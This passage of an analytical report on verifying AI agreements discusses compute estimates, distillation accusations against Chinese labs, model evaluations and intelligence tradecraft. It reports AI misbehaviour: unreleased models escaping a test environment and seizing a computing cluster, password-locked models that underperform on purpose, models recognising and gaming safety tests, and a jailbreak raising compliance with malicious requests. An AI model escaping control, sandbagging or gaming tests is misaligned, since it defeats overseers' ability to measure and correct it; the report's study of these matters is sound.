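Finally, the developer may have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, some of the computation behind the new model's abilities took place in another company's data center, where nobody monitoring the developer would count it.

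### One run, two models

The table compares two developers that each carry out the 10^26 FLOP run. "Effective computation" is the amount a third developer would need to build an equally capable model with ordinary current methods and no distillation. The first multiplier follows from the threefold yearly improvement, and the others are assumptions.

| | Weaker developer | Stronger developer |
|---|---|---|
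| Training methods | A year behind (÷3) | A year ahead (×3) |
| Data | Poorly filtered (÷2) | Well chosen (×2) |
| Later training | Ordinary (×1) | Extensive (×3) |
| Distillation | None (×1) | Heavy (×2) |
| Effective computation | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

The stronger model has 216 times the effective computation of the weaker one. Effective computation at the frontier has been doubling about every three months, and at that rate the two models are about two years apart. If an agreement capped capability at the level that ordinary methods reach with 10^27 FLOP, the stronger model would exceed the cap and the weaker one would fall well short of it. But an outside observer would see the same chips, power use and schedule for both.

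These are extreme cases. If the four factors varied independently, they would rarely all point the same way. Combining them as independent errors (by adding the squares of their logarithms) gives a range of about 18-fold, or 13 months. The true range is probably between this and the range set by the extreme cases, because a laboratory with excellent methods is likely to have good data as well.

### What DeepSeek said its models cost

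The best-known public attempt to compare a Chinese model's cost with its abilities concerns DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. In September 2025 it added that training V3 further to produce its reasoning model, R1, had cost $294,000. Many readers concluded that a frontier model now cost less than $6 million.

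The reported chip-hours are plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures by six gives a training total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported hours, each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a third of its maximum speed with 16-bit numbers. An analyst can confirm the parameter count from the published weights but must rely on DeepSeek for the token count.

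The dispute over DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is mostly about what it leaves out. DeepSeek's own report excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments and of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and American officials have disputed which chips it used. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three American agencies also object that the figure excludes the cost of data DeepSeek obtained through distillation.

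That objection is weak if it refers to what DeepSeek would have paid for the data. Even 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good commercial model in 2025. The objection is much stronger if it refers to what American companies spent to build the models that produced the answers.

Other developers' figures need the same care. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* cites a CNBC report that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $4.6 million to train. An intelligence officer needs to know whether that figure covers one successful run or the whole program, because only the whole program's cost is much of a guide to what a rival would need to repeat the work.

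### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. The companies allegedly hid their requests behind cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations", and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one.

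Much of this evidence probably came from the American companies, because they can see who queries their models and what those users ask. The companies had already published some of it. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) describes a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

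Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. The company could recognise a campaign only by linking the accounts. Logs of such exchanges can also show which skills a rival is trying to acquire. According to The Next Web, the agencies accused MiniMax of extracting reasoning data and StepFun of extracting reasoning and coding abilities.

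The logs don't show what the developer did with the answers, or how much they improved its model. The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work therefore needs other evidence, such as internal messages or tests of the finished models. American AI companies also benefit when officials treat Chinese competitors as thieves, and the Chinese embassy called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The agencies said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. If two governments had an AI agreement, it would matter a great deal whether one of them had ordered such a campaign or merely known about it.

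Distillation is also very hard to detect by monitoring computation. Sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each contain 32 billion tokens. Training a model like V3 on them once would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which 200 H100s could do in a day. That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would begin to require approval. The company that owns the stronger model is in the best position to notice distillation, unless a foreign collector can see inside the developer's network.

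A distilled model may also be weaker than it looks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that these campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Testing can show whether the models do match.

### Testing models that anyone can download

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which makes testing much easier than it was with Soviet missiles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, downloads the weights and runs the models on its own servers. The developer can't watch the test or switch the model, and CAISI can repeat the test as often as it likes.

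In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That December CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

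The most useful evaluation for an intelligence analyst is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used its own set of tests, some of them private, and concluded that the model was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
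|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

One possible explanation is that V4 had seen public questions or similar ones during training. DeepSeek could also have chosen tests that suited its model, whereas CAISI committed to its set before it saw the results. Either way, an analyst who relied on the developer's figures would have put the model six months too close to the frontier.

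CAISI combines the tests with a method from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as a question with difficulty *δ*, and estimates both from the results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A single score doesn't show how uneven the results in the table are, so an analyst worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking results separately.

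Measuring the gap between models in months is convenient for officials, but the result depends on the analyst's method. A Chinese model usually falls between two American releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 points out that comparing it with either one overstates or understates the gap, and prefers to fit a smooth trend to all the models. However, a smooth trend can hide a sudden jump.

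In July 2026 Z.AI's GLM-5.2 came out about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.AI had placed its coding ability between two much newer Anthropic models, but according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. The three agencies say Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. If that data went into GLM-5.2, it did not make the model as capable as those two, though some of it may have arrived too late to be used. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

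CAISI has political reasons to find that American models are better. When it published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". But it has also reported results that favor Chinese models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 cheaper on five of seven tests. DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the results on public tests can rerun those tests.

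### Testing through somebody else's service

If a developer offers a model only as an online service, a foreign tester can question the model but can't see or change it. The developer can log the questions, which spoils a private test for later use. It can also refuse to answer or send the tester to a different model. The American agencies' advisory recommends that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. A government testing a foreign model would send thousands of difficult questions, so it might look just like a distiller and could receive deliberately weakened answers.

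Even testers with friendly access can be limited in what they learn. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company's planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted restricted them to selected hacking tests. They based its overall hacking score on a single benchmark, so that score is more uncertain than those of other models.

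Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

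An average can hide an important ability, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can make 22 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulation had no defenders, and on a real network the early failures might alert someone. But a government that reported only the average would understate what a patient attacker could do.

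### Internal results and observed use

A laboratory's own test results are often better evidence than an outsider's, because its engineers know how to get the most out of the model. But a foreign government could only obtain them through an intrusion or a human source, and the results could be planted or incomplete.

The remaining method is to watch what the model does. If a rival's hackers start exploiting difficult new flaws much faster, or one of its laboratories solves problems that no public model can, the rival may have a stronger model. But the hackers could also be using another developer's model. The Artex tool, for example, relied on outside models, so attacks with it revealed little about what Chinese developers had built.

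Using an unreleased model can accidentally expose its abilities to outsiders. According to the Institute for Progress, unreleased OpenAI models were behind the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Several copies worked together to break out of a restricted test environment and take over one of OpenAI's computing clusters before attacking outside services. The attack gave outsiders evidence of abilities they could not yet test.

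### Unreleased models are the hardest case

The American evaluations of Chinese models described above all covered models that their developers had released or were about to release. A state that secretly broke a cap on capability would have no reason to publish the weights or sell access. Analysts would then lose both kinds of outside testing and have to rely on internal records, human sources and signs of use.

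Those tests can still help with a secret model, because they show how much capability a developer usually gets from its computation. If an analyst knows roughly how much computing went into several of a laboratory's released models, the results will show whether its methods are better or worse than average. If this narrows the ninefold uncertainty about training methods in the earlier example to threefold, the combined range falls from about 18-fold to ninefold, or from 13 months to ten, assuming independent errors. That is a useful improvement, but it holds only if the secret project uses similar methods and a similar amount of distillation.

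Even American officials know little about the gap between American companies' internal and public models. The Institute for Progress wants the companies to disclose that gap, along with the share of computing they use for each stage of training, and notes that almost no law requires this. It adds that neither California's nor New York's main AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident.

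### Models that underperform on tests

Developers usually want their models to look strong because they are selling them. Under a cap on capability, they would want their models to look weak, and tests that detect exaggeration, such as private sets of questions, would not necessarily detect hidden ability.

A developer can train a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a secret password. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models and found that a little further training often restored the hidden skill without the password. Testers who have the weights can do this training themselves, but those who can only query the model would have to guess the password.

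The model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never showing such awareness to showing it nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Good behavior is less reassuring when a model recognizes the test, although recognition doesn't mean that the model will hide its abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with another House committee that Chinese models' behavior and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

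Simple mistakes by the testers can have the same effect. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics unless CAISI used a prompt that Z.AI recommended. To guard against such errors, CAISI first checks that it can reproduce some of the developer's published scores, but a developer that wanted its model to look weak could undermine this check by publishing low scores.

Verifying some limits would require judging how a model would behave as well as what it can do. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights give no comparable outward sign of whether the model would escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

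### Who makes these judgments in Washington

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to work together to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models. The plan doesn't assign one office to interpret test results and intercepted messages together.

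The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to become the government's central source of AI expertise, with at least $84 million a year, 184 staff and a direct line to a senior official. Some of its staff would work inside American AI companies, which would help them learn how much capability a given amount of training produces. They need this knowledge to interpret a foreign training run. But the institute also wants CAISI to sign contracts with the companies to support their research, which could make CAISI seem less neutral when it compares their models with Chinese ones.

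The institute recommends a joint NSA, CIA and FBI organisation, working in one place, to collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, researchers, computer systems and chip companies. Analysts who specialise in Chinese technology would get all the raw reports from intercepts and human sources, and the agencies would hire private AI experts to help interpret them. The institute also wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor foreign computing.

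The case for bringing the evidence together is strong. Someone who tests GLM-5.2 may recognise a training method that a China specialist would miss in an intercepted message, while the specialist may know that the engineer who sent the message tends to exaggerate. But if every analyst sees all the raw reports, one careless or disloyal person could expose many more sources. The agencies could reduce that risk by removing details that identify a source, though analysts sometimes need those details to judge whether the source could have known what a model can do.

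## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Analysts trying to determine whether a rival is hiding an AI project usually have several weak pieces of evidence from test results, intercepts and agents' reports, and rarely one that settles the question. They must decide how far each piece should change their minds. Simple probability calculations can show whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, though they can't make the evidence any better.

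### Combining two reports

Suppose analysts see a 5% chance that a rival has a covert project. An agent then reports that a ministry has moved AI engineers to an unnamed site. The analysts judge that they would be five times as likely to receive such a report if the project existed as if it didn't. Later an allied service passes on an intercepted call about the site, which they judge three times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't.

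Suppose the rival has a covert project in 500 of 10,000 situations that looked the same to the analysts before either report arrived. If the agent's report would arrive in half of those 500 and a tenth of the other 9,500, 250 situations with a project and 950 without one remain, so the chance of a project is 250 in 1,200, or 21%. If the intercept would then arrive in 30% of the 250 and 10% of the 950, 75 situations with a project and 95 without one remain, and the chance rises to 44%.

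The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by five and then by three gives 15 to 19, which is again 44%.

This assumes the two reports are independent. If the caller was only repeating what the agent had said, the intercept adds nothing and the chance stays at 21%. If the caller had heard the agent's story but also knew a little more, the intercept might justify a multiplier of 1.5, which would raise the chance to 28%. Analysts therefore need to know how each source learned what it reported. The AI-generated fakes that Mulligan warns about could make this harder, since one fabricator could produce several documents that seem to come from different people.

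The starting figure matters just as much. With the same two independent reports, an analyst who started at 1% would reach 13%, and one who started at 20% would reach 79%. Analysts have to estimate it from the rival's motives, past conduct and access to chips, and reasonable people will disagree. The multipliers are also guesses, but analysts who write all these numbers down can at least see which one they disagree about.

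### When searchers find nothing

Silence is evidence too, but its value depends on how good the search was. Suppose the analysts start at 5% and receive no reports of a covert project for two years. If they had a 50% chance each year of detecting a real project, they would miss one for two years running a quarter of the time. The chance that one exists falls to

0.05 × 0.25 / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95) = 1.3%

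If searchers have a 10% chance each year of detecting a secret AI project, they will miss a real one 81% of the time over two years. Finding nothing in that period would lower a 5% estimate that the project exists only to 4.1%. A government told that nothing has been found therefore needs to ask how likely the searchers were to find something.

The formula also assumes that each year's search is independent. If the searchers missed the project in the first year because they were looking in the wrong province, and they looked there again in the second, the second search adds no evidence. With a 50% chance of detection each year, the probability that a project exists would then be 2.6% instead of 1.3%. The estimate also doesn't cover any project the rival starts after the analysts finish their report.

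Agencies could estimate their detection rate by testing themselves. For example, they could ask a team to find a friendly country's data centers without using the public list, then count how many it misses. The estimate would probably be too high, because the friendly country wouldn't be trying to hide its data centers.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programs, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its banned programs. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. The teams concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons in the early 1990s, much as Hussein Kamel had told inspectors in 1995.

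Three official reviews examined what had gone wrong. The Senate Intelligence Committee and Lord Butler's British inquiry reported in July 2004, and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in March 2005.

The claim about biological weapons relied heavily on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed "Curveball". He had sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological agents. The Germans shared his information with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him in 2000 and 2001. The Germans did not let the CIA question him until 2004, when it concluded that he had made the story up. By then Secretary of State Colin Powell had repeated the claims at the United Nations. In 2011 Curveball publicly admitted lying.

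A hundred reports from one person count as only one source. Analysts thought they had other sources, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator. Nobody withdrew that informant's original report, and analysts kept using it. Another informant later recanted. The Silberman-Robb commission also found that repeated items in the president's daily briefings gave the impression of many confirming reports when there were very few sources.

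The same thing happened with a claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. The CIA received several reports from a foreign intelligence service and later concluded that they were based on forged documents. The Butler review nevertheless found that British officials had credible intelligence of their own that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Analysts should therefore trace the origin of each report before accepting or rejecting the whole claim.

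Analysts also thought that more trucks were visiting suspected chemical weapons sites in Iraq, but the commission found that satellites had started photographing the sites more often. An analyst who orders more images of Chinese data centers could likewise mistake the extra coverage for extra activity.

Evidence that Iraq had no weapons programs had little effect, because analysts could explain it as deception. Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a building, but satellite images showed a wall that would have blocked them. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. That was possible, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years. But the wall should still have weakened Curveball's story, because a clear path would have supported it.

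The Senate committee criticised analysts for "layering", or building one assessment on another without carrying forward the doubts. If three steps in an argument are each 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is about 51% likely, but an analyst who treats each step as settled will report the conclusion as nearly certain.

Western governments had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. Butler thought that British assessments then overcorrected, so worst-case estimates risked becoming the accepted view. An agency that has just missed a secret AI project would be under similar pressure to overcorrect.

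In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a large military complex near Beijing could hide an AI data center. Webster acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that a government running a covert program would try to hide the evidence. This is a fair reason to give the missing evidence little weight, but it can't make a hidden data center more likely, because an observer would be at least as likely to see nothing if there were no data center.

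According to The Washington Times (2025), Michael Kuiken, a member of a congressional commission on China, said Americans should assume "at all times" that China's best AI is hidden. This assumption is no use to someone judging compliance, because no evidence could change it. It may be sensible for a military planner, who has to prepare for the worst.

### How much computing could China hide?

The most detailed public estimate of what a covert project could obtain comes from the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 the group proposed a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The two countries would declare their chips and let each other inspect their data centers. The group then estimated how much China could hold back.

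The AI Futures Project assumed that the United States carries out the group's *Plan A* competently and that China starts a competent diversion effort a year before the deal. Under those conditions, the group estimated that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". This is an 80% range, so the group thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but one of the group's members noted in the discussion of *Plan A* that this does not account for the chance of later detection.

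The group first estimates how many chips could escape the declarations. Most AI chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators can trace many of the rest through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts the share they could locate at 98.5%. The article summarizes a plan its author contributed to, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

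Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the group also worked through how a covert project might operate. It imagined China building a secret site beneath a hydroelectric power station, and calculated how much power the site would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how quickly the project would advance. The scenario gives the project about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Supplying that much computing power with chips like Nvidia's GB200 would take roughly 440 MW at the 2 kW per chip assumed earlier, which explains why the scenario places the site at a power station.

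The last step is to estimate how much the hidden computing could achieve. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing for research makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, six times slower. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. A covert project with 1.5 million would have about a 67th as much computing as all the open research combined. If the sixfold rule holds over that whole range, the project would need about 26 years to do what the open projects do in one. With the ends of the group's range for the rule, 3.5 and eight, it would need about 10 or 44 years.

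Those figures are much less reassuring about a fixed limit on computation than about a race between hidden and open projects. In the scenario, 0.1% of the world's computing is 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 145 days. The median amount could do it in 19 days. An intelligence service checking a cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore have to find projects that the AI Futures Project considers too small to be an urgent danger.

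The main objection is that a covert project might not need much computing. In the discussion of the plan's release by the AI Futures Project, one commenter predicted that researchers would find a far more efficient way to train AI, which could then run on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replies that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, open projects without a deal would get there in a few months, which would be even more dangerous. That is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't help a government that already has one, because only the hidden project would be breaking the limit.

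The plan could make this worse because it would require companies to publish their research, and the group's scenario describes one new training method as a potential "huge gift" to covert projects. The group tries to reduce the risk by limiting new methods and having progress come mainly from more chips, which a covert project can't copy.

Other commenters thought the group was too worried. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70%, and noted that chips may wear out after about five years. If so, a project that needed more than a decade would have to smuggle in replacements at least twice. The 70% figure is one person's judgment about a world where both powers had destroyed their chip industries, so it may be too high under the plan, which would leave many more chips to divert.

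The assumption of a one-year head start may be too generous to the searchers. Epoch AI found that documented smuggling alone comes to about a quarter of the computing power China acquired legally or made itself. Most of those chips probably belong to companies rather than to a secret state project, but their owners already have reason not to declare them. The public count of AI chips also left about 5% unaccounted for, compared with the 1.5% in the plan. Inspectors with access to sales records should do better than outside researchers, but nobody has shown they could do three times better.

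The estimate also concerns only "unambiguous" evidence, so the United States could suspect a project with 44% confidence within the estimated range and still lack proof. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more work could significantly improve the analysis.

### The record with secret nuclear programs

Governments have searched for secret nuclear programs since the 1940s, and the results give some idea of what intelligence services can do.

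| Program | What outsiders found | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Fallout from the first bomb test, within days | The pace of the program: the CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date |
| China, 1964 | The test site, before the first test | The type of bomb: analysts expected plutonium, but it used uranium |
| Iraq, before 1991 | Some suspicious purchases | Much of the enrichment program, including a method that analysts considered obsolete |
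| Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor, before it started operating | The reactor's purpose, for most of the years it took to build |
| North Korea, 2010 | Signs of work on enrichment | A hall of about 2,000 centrifuges, until officials showed it to American visitors |

Outsiders usually learned that a program existed before the country had a usable weapon, but they often misjudged its speed or methods. In 2002 they reported that Iraq had revived its program when it had not. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) concludes that inspectors and national intelligence together kept the chance of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. It also notes that detection tended to improve in bursts after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's earlier program led to broader inspection powers, and the exposure of the Khan network led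 to better tracking of trade.

Intelligence agencies' record of detecting secret weapons programs probably looks better than it should, because it leaves out programs that were never discovered. South Africa admitted in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Outsiders had suspected a program since at least 1977, when satellites photographed a test site. If a country had built no test site and never admitted to its program, the program might be missing from the record.

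There are stronger reasons to doubt that the record applies to AI. Allison and Herzog explain that producing uranium or plutonium for a bomb requires large plants or gives off detectable emissions, whereas a country can assemble the weapon in small laboratories. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material. Large AI data centers resemble those plants, but AI research is more like the laboratory work, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that it looks harder to detect than past weapons programs. Highly enriched uranium and the centrifuges that make it also have far fewer innocent uses than AI chips.

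The other difference is that searchers have less time to find an AI training run. Suppose a search has a 15% chance of finding a project in any given year. It would find 62% of projects that last six years, about as long as Syria spent on its reactor, but only 4% of 100-day training runs. The figure for AI would be higher if the developer had to build a site first instead of diverting an existing one, because searchers could also detect the project during construction.

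Allison and Herzog's model shows how little anyone can calculate here. They give detection a starting score of 50 and concealment a score of 20 to reflect the current consensus that detectors are ahead, then explore how AI might change the gap. They say the index is not meant to predict anything. An analyst could reasonably argue from the nuclear record that a secret AI project employing thousands of people for years would probably be noticed. The record gives much less support for the same claim about a small or short project.

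### How to word a finding

Readers can badly misunderstand a careful judgment if its wording is vague. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who supervised the estimate, had meant about a 65% chance. He asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to their terms:

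| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

This is much better than "serious possibility", but it would still hide the main lesson of the worked example, because 21% and 44% both count as "unlikely" even though the second is more than twice the first. A compliance finding should give the number and a range as well as the word. If reasonable starting probabilities run from 2% to 10%, two independent reports raise them to between 23% and 63%.

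A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the likelihood of the event. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. American intelligence standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

A single finding can also contain claims that deserve different levels of confidence. In 2007 American agencies had high confidence that the Syrian building was a nuclear reactor but only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found the plant Syria would need to extract plutonium from the fuel. For AI, analysts might have high confidence that a building is a data center, moderate confidence that it is training a large model, and low confidence that the run exceeds the limit. If they reported only "high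 confidence in a covert AI site", officials could easily assume it applied to all three claims.

Intelligence assessments should define their key terms in the main text. In November 2007 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its "nuclear weapons program" in 2003. They defined the term in a footnote as weapon design and secret uranium work, not the enrichment that Iran was openly continuing, and many readers missed the distinction. Analysts who report that a rival has "stopped frontier training" would need to state whether that includes further training of existing models.

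An estimate should also show who disagrees, on which point and why, since an office that specialises in centrifuges deserves more weight on a question about centrifuges than a larger agency that doesn't. In the 2002 Iraq estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. The CIA believed that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges, but the Energy Department's experts thought they were probably for something else. The tubes turned out to be for rockets. The public version of the estimate did not say which agencies disagreed, and it left out many phrases such as "we judge" that marked a claim as opinion.

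Specialists may be especially likely to disagree about AI. A comment on the essay *AI 2040*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that in nuclear deterrence radar can clearly show missiles in the air, whereas experts known for disagreeing would have to interpret any evidence of dangerous AI development. Averaging their views into one moderate sentence would hide that some see an emergency and others see nothing.

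A finding should also state what would change it. For the worked example, it might read:

> We estimate a 44% chance that the rival has a covert AI project, with a range of 23% to 63%. Our confidence is low because the judgment depends on one agent and one intercepted call. One office puts the chance at 21% because it believes the caller was repeating the agent's story. If we confirm that, we will lower our estimate to 21%. Imagery would reveal the site of such a project four times out of five. If it shows nothing, our estimate will fall to about 14%. We have no evidence about the size of any training run.

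The last sentence matters because a covert project and a violation of a computing limit are different claims. The paragraph also leaves the response to officials. A 44% chance of a covert project could easily justify asking for an inspection, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. But sabotage on the same evidence would more likely than not hit a state that had no covert project.

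## Showing a violation without losing the source

A government that believes a rival has broken an AI agreement usually has to convince others, such as an ally whose help it needs with sanctions or a council that can order an inspection. They will want details, and those details can show the rival how the government found out.

Suppose 400 people know that a laboratory is running a forbidden training job. If a foreign minister says only that the laboratory is cheating, its security staff have 400 suspects and can't rule out an intercept. If the minister adds the building and the start date, the suspects narrow to the perhaps 60 people who knew both. If the minister quotes a memo that went to 12 people, the staff will question those 12 and search every computer that held the memo. But of the three statements, only the quoted memo would persuade a skeptical ally. The United States faced the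 same problem when Moscow asked it which telemetry channels it needed.

### Carnegie and Carson's account

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the American political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A government gains "incrimination benefits" if it can prove a rival's violation, but faces "adaptation costs" if the rival or anyone else then changes its behavior to avoid detection. In the 1990s, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. According to an account the book cites, this allowed Serbian leaders to return to the graves and scatter the evidence.

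The dilemma arises only when exposing a violation would both benefit the government and compromise its source. Disclosure does little harm if the target already knows about the collection method or can't do anything about it. If the violator is a friendly state, the government has little reason to expose the violation.

Governments often try to avoid the dilemma by publishing a conclusion without the evidence. Carnegie and Carson argue that other states then can't check the claim or build on it, and may suspect manipulation because the accuser usually has a stake in the result. Sharing the evidence only with close allies can leave out countries whose support is needed. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear program, but need votes from Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

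Their solution is an international organisation that takes the evidence in confidence, has its own experts check it, and publishes only the experts' conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia shows how this can work. The United States had held back intelligence about senior leaders, but shared more after the tribunal adopted rules to protect it, and this helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

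In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea on the IAEA. They compiled data on the intelligence states gave the agency and analysed the known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The first result is more convincing than the second. Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War helped make the reforms possible, but it may also have changed how many governments wanted nuclear weapons. Inspectors gained broader powers in the same decade, which could have discouraged secret facilities even without shared intelligence. The study also can't show what share of their intelligence governments handed over, because outsiders don't know what they withheld.

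### What each choice can achieve

| What the government does | Whom it can convince | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Protests privately | The violator, that someone has noticed | Surprise, and perhaps the source if the violator investigates |
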